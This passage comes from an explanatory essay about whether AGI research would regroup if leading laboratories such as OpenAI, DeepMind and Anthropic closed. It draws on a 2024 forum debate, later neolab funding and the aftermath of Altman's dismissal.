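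Much of a late starter's work also repeats what others have done, as Microsoft's copy of BERT did. Such a programme does more to increase competition and lower prices than to improve the most advanced models, at least until it catches up.

### Whether researchers would regroup without a leader

In an online forum debate around the start of 2024, one participant argued that the leading laboratories were unusually dependent on their leaders' conviction. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had pursued AGI when most investors and scientists thought it was fringe. The participant expected that if all three laboratories closed, their researchers would scatter. Some would lack the skill to lead a company, and others would join firms that wanted better products but had no plan for AGI. To recreate the effort, somebody would have to bring together the talent, the aim, billions of dollars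 and the ability to organise a large team. The participant compared this to the Manhattan Project and suggested that without such a push, AGI might arrive decades later.

Critics replied that Meta and Inflection were already trying, and that many researchers at the three laboratories wanted AGI themselves and would found new organisations. Investors had come to believe in AGI too. One critic compared the argument to the idea that inventions depend on lone geniuses. Several people invented the telephone at nearly the same time, and the critic argued that cheap, powerful chips had made modern AI possible, so somebody would build it as long as manufacturers kept selling the chips.

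Events since then mostly support the critics. Investors put $23 billion into 29 neolabs in two years, many led by people from the big laboratories, and DeepSeek's founder had never worked at one. Inflection, which the original participant had dismissed as a company without vision, supplied the head of Microsoft's programme. But this happened during a boom, and the argument was about the period after three leading laboratories had closed, when investors might be much more nervous and thousands of researchers would be seeking funding at once.

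In October 2022 Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a small open model, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI released no open-weight language model until August 2025, and new laboratories raised plenty of money in the meantime.

Altman's dismissal is the closest thing to a test of the forum argument. Within days, more than 700 employees were ready to regroup at Microsoft, much faster than the argument implies. But they would have been following a particular leader to an employer that had already offered them jobs and had the chips. If Altman had retired and Microsoft had offered nothing, many of them would probably have gone separately to Google, Anthropic and Meta, leaving the field with most of its researchers but one fewer programme.
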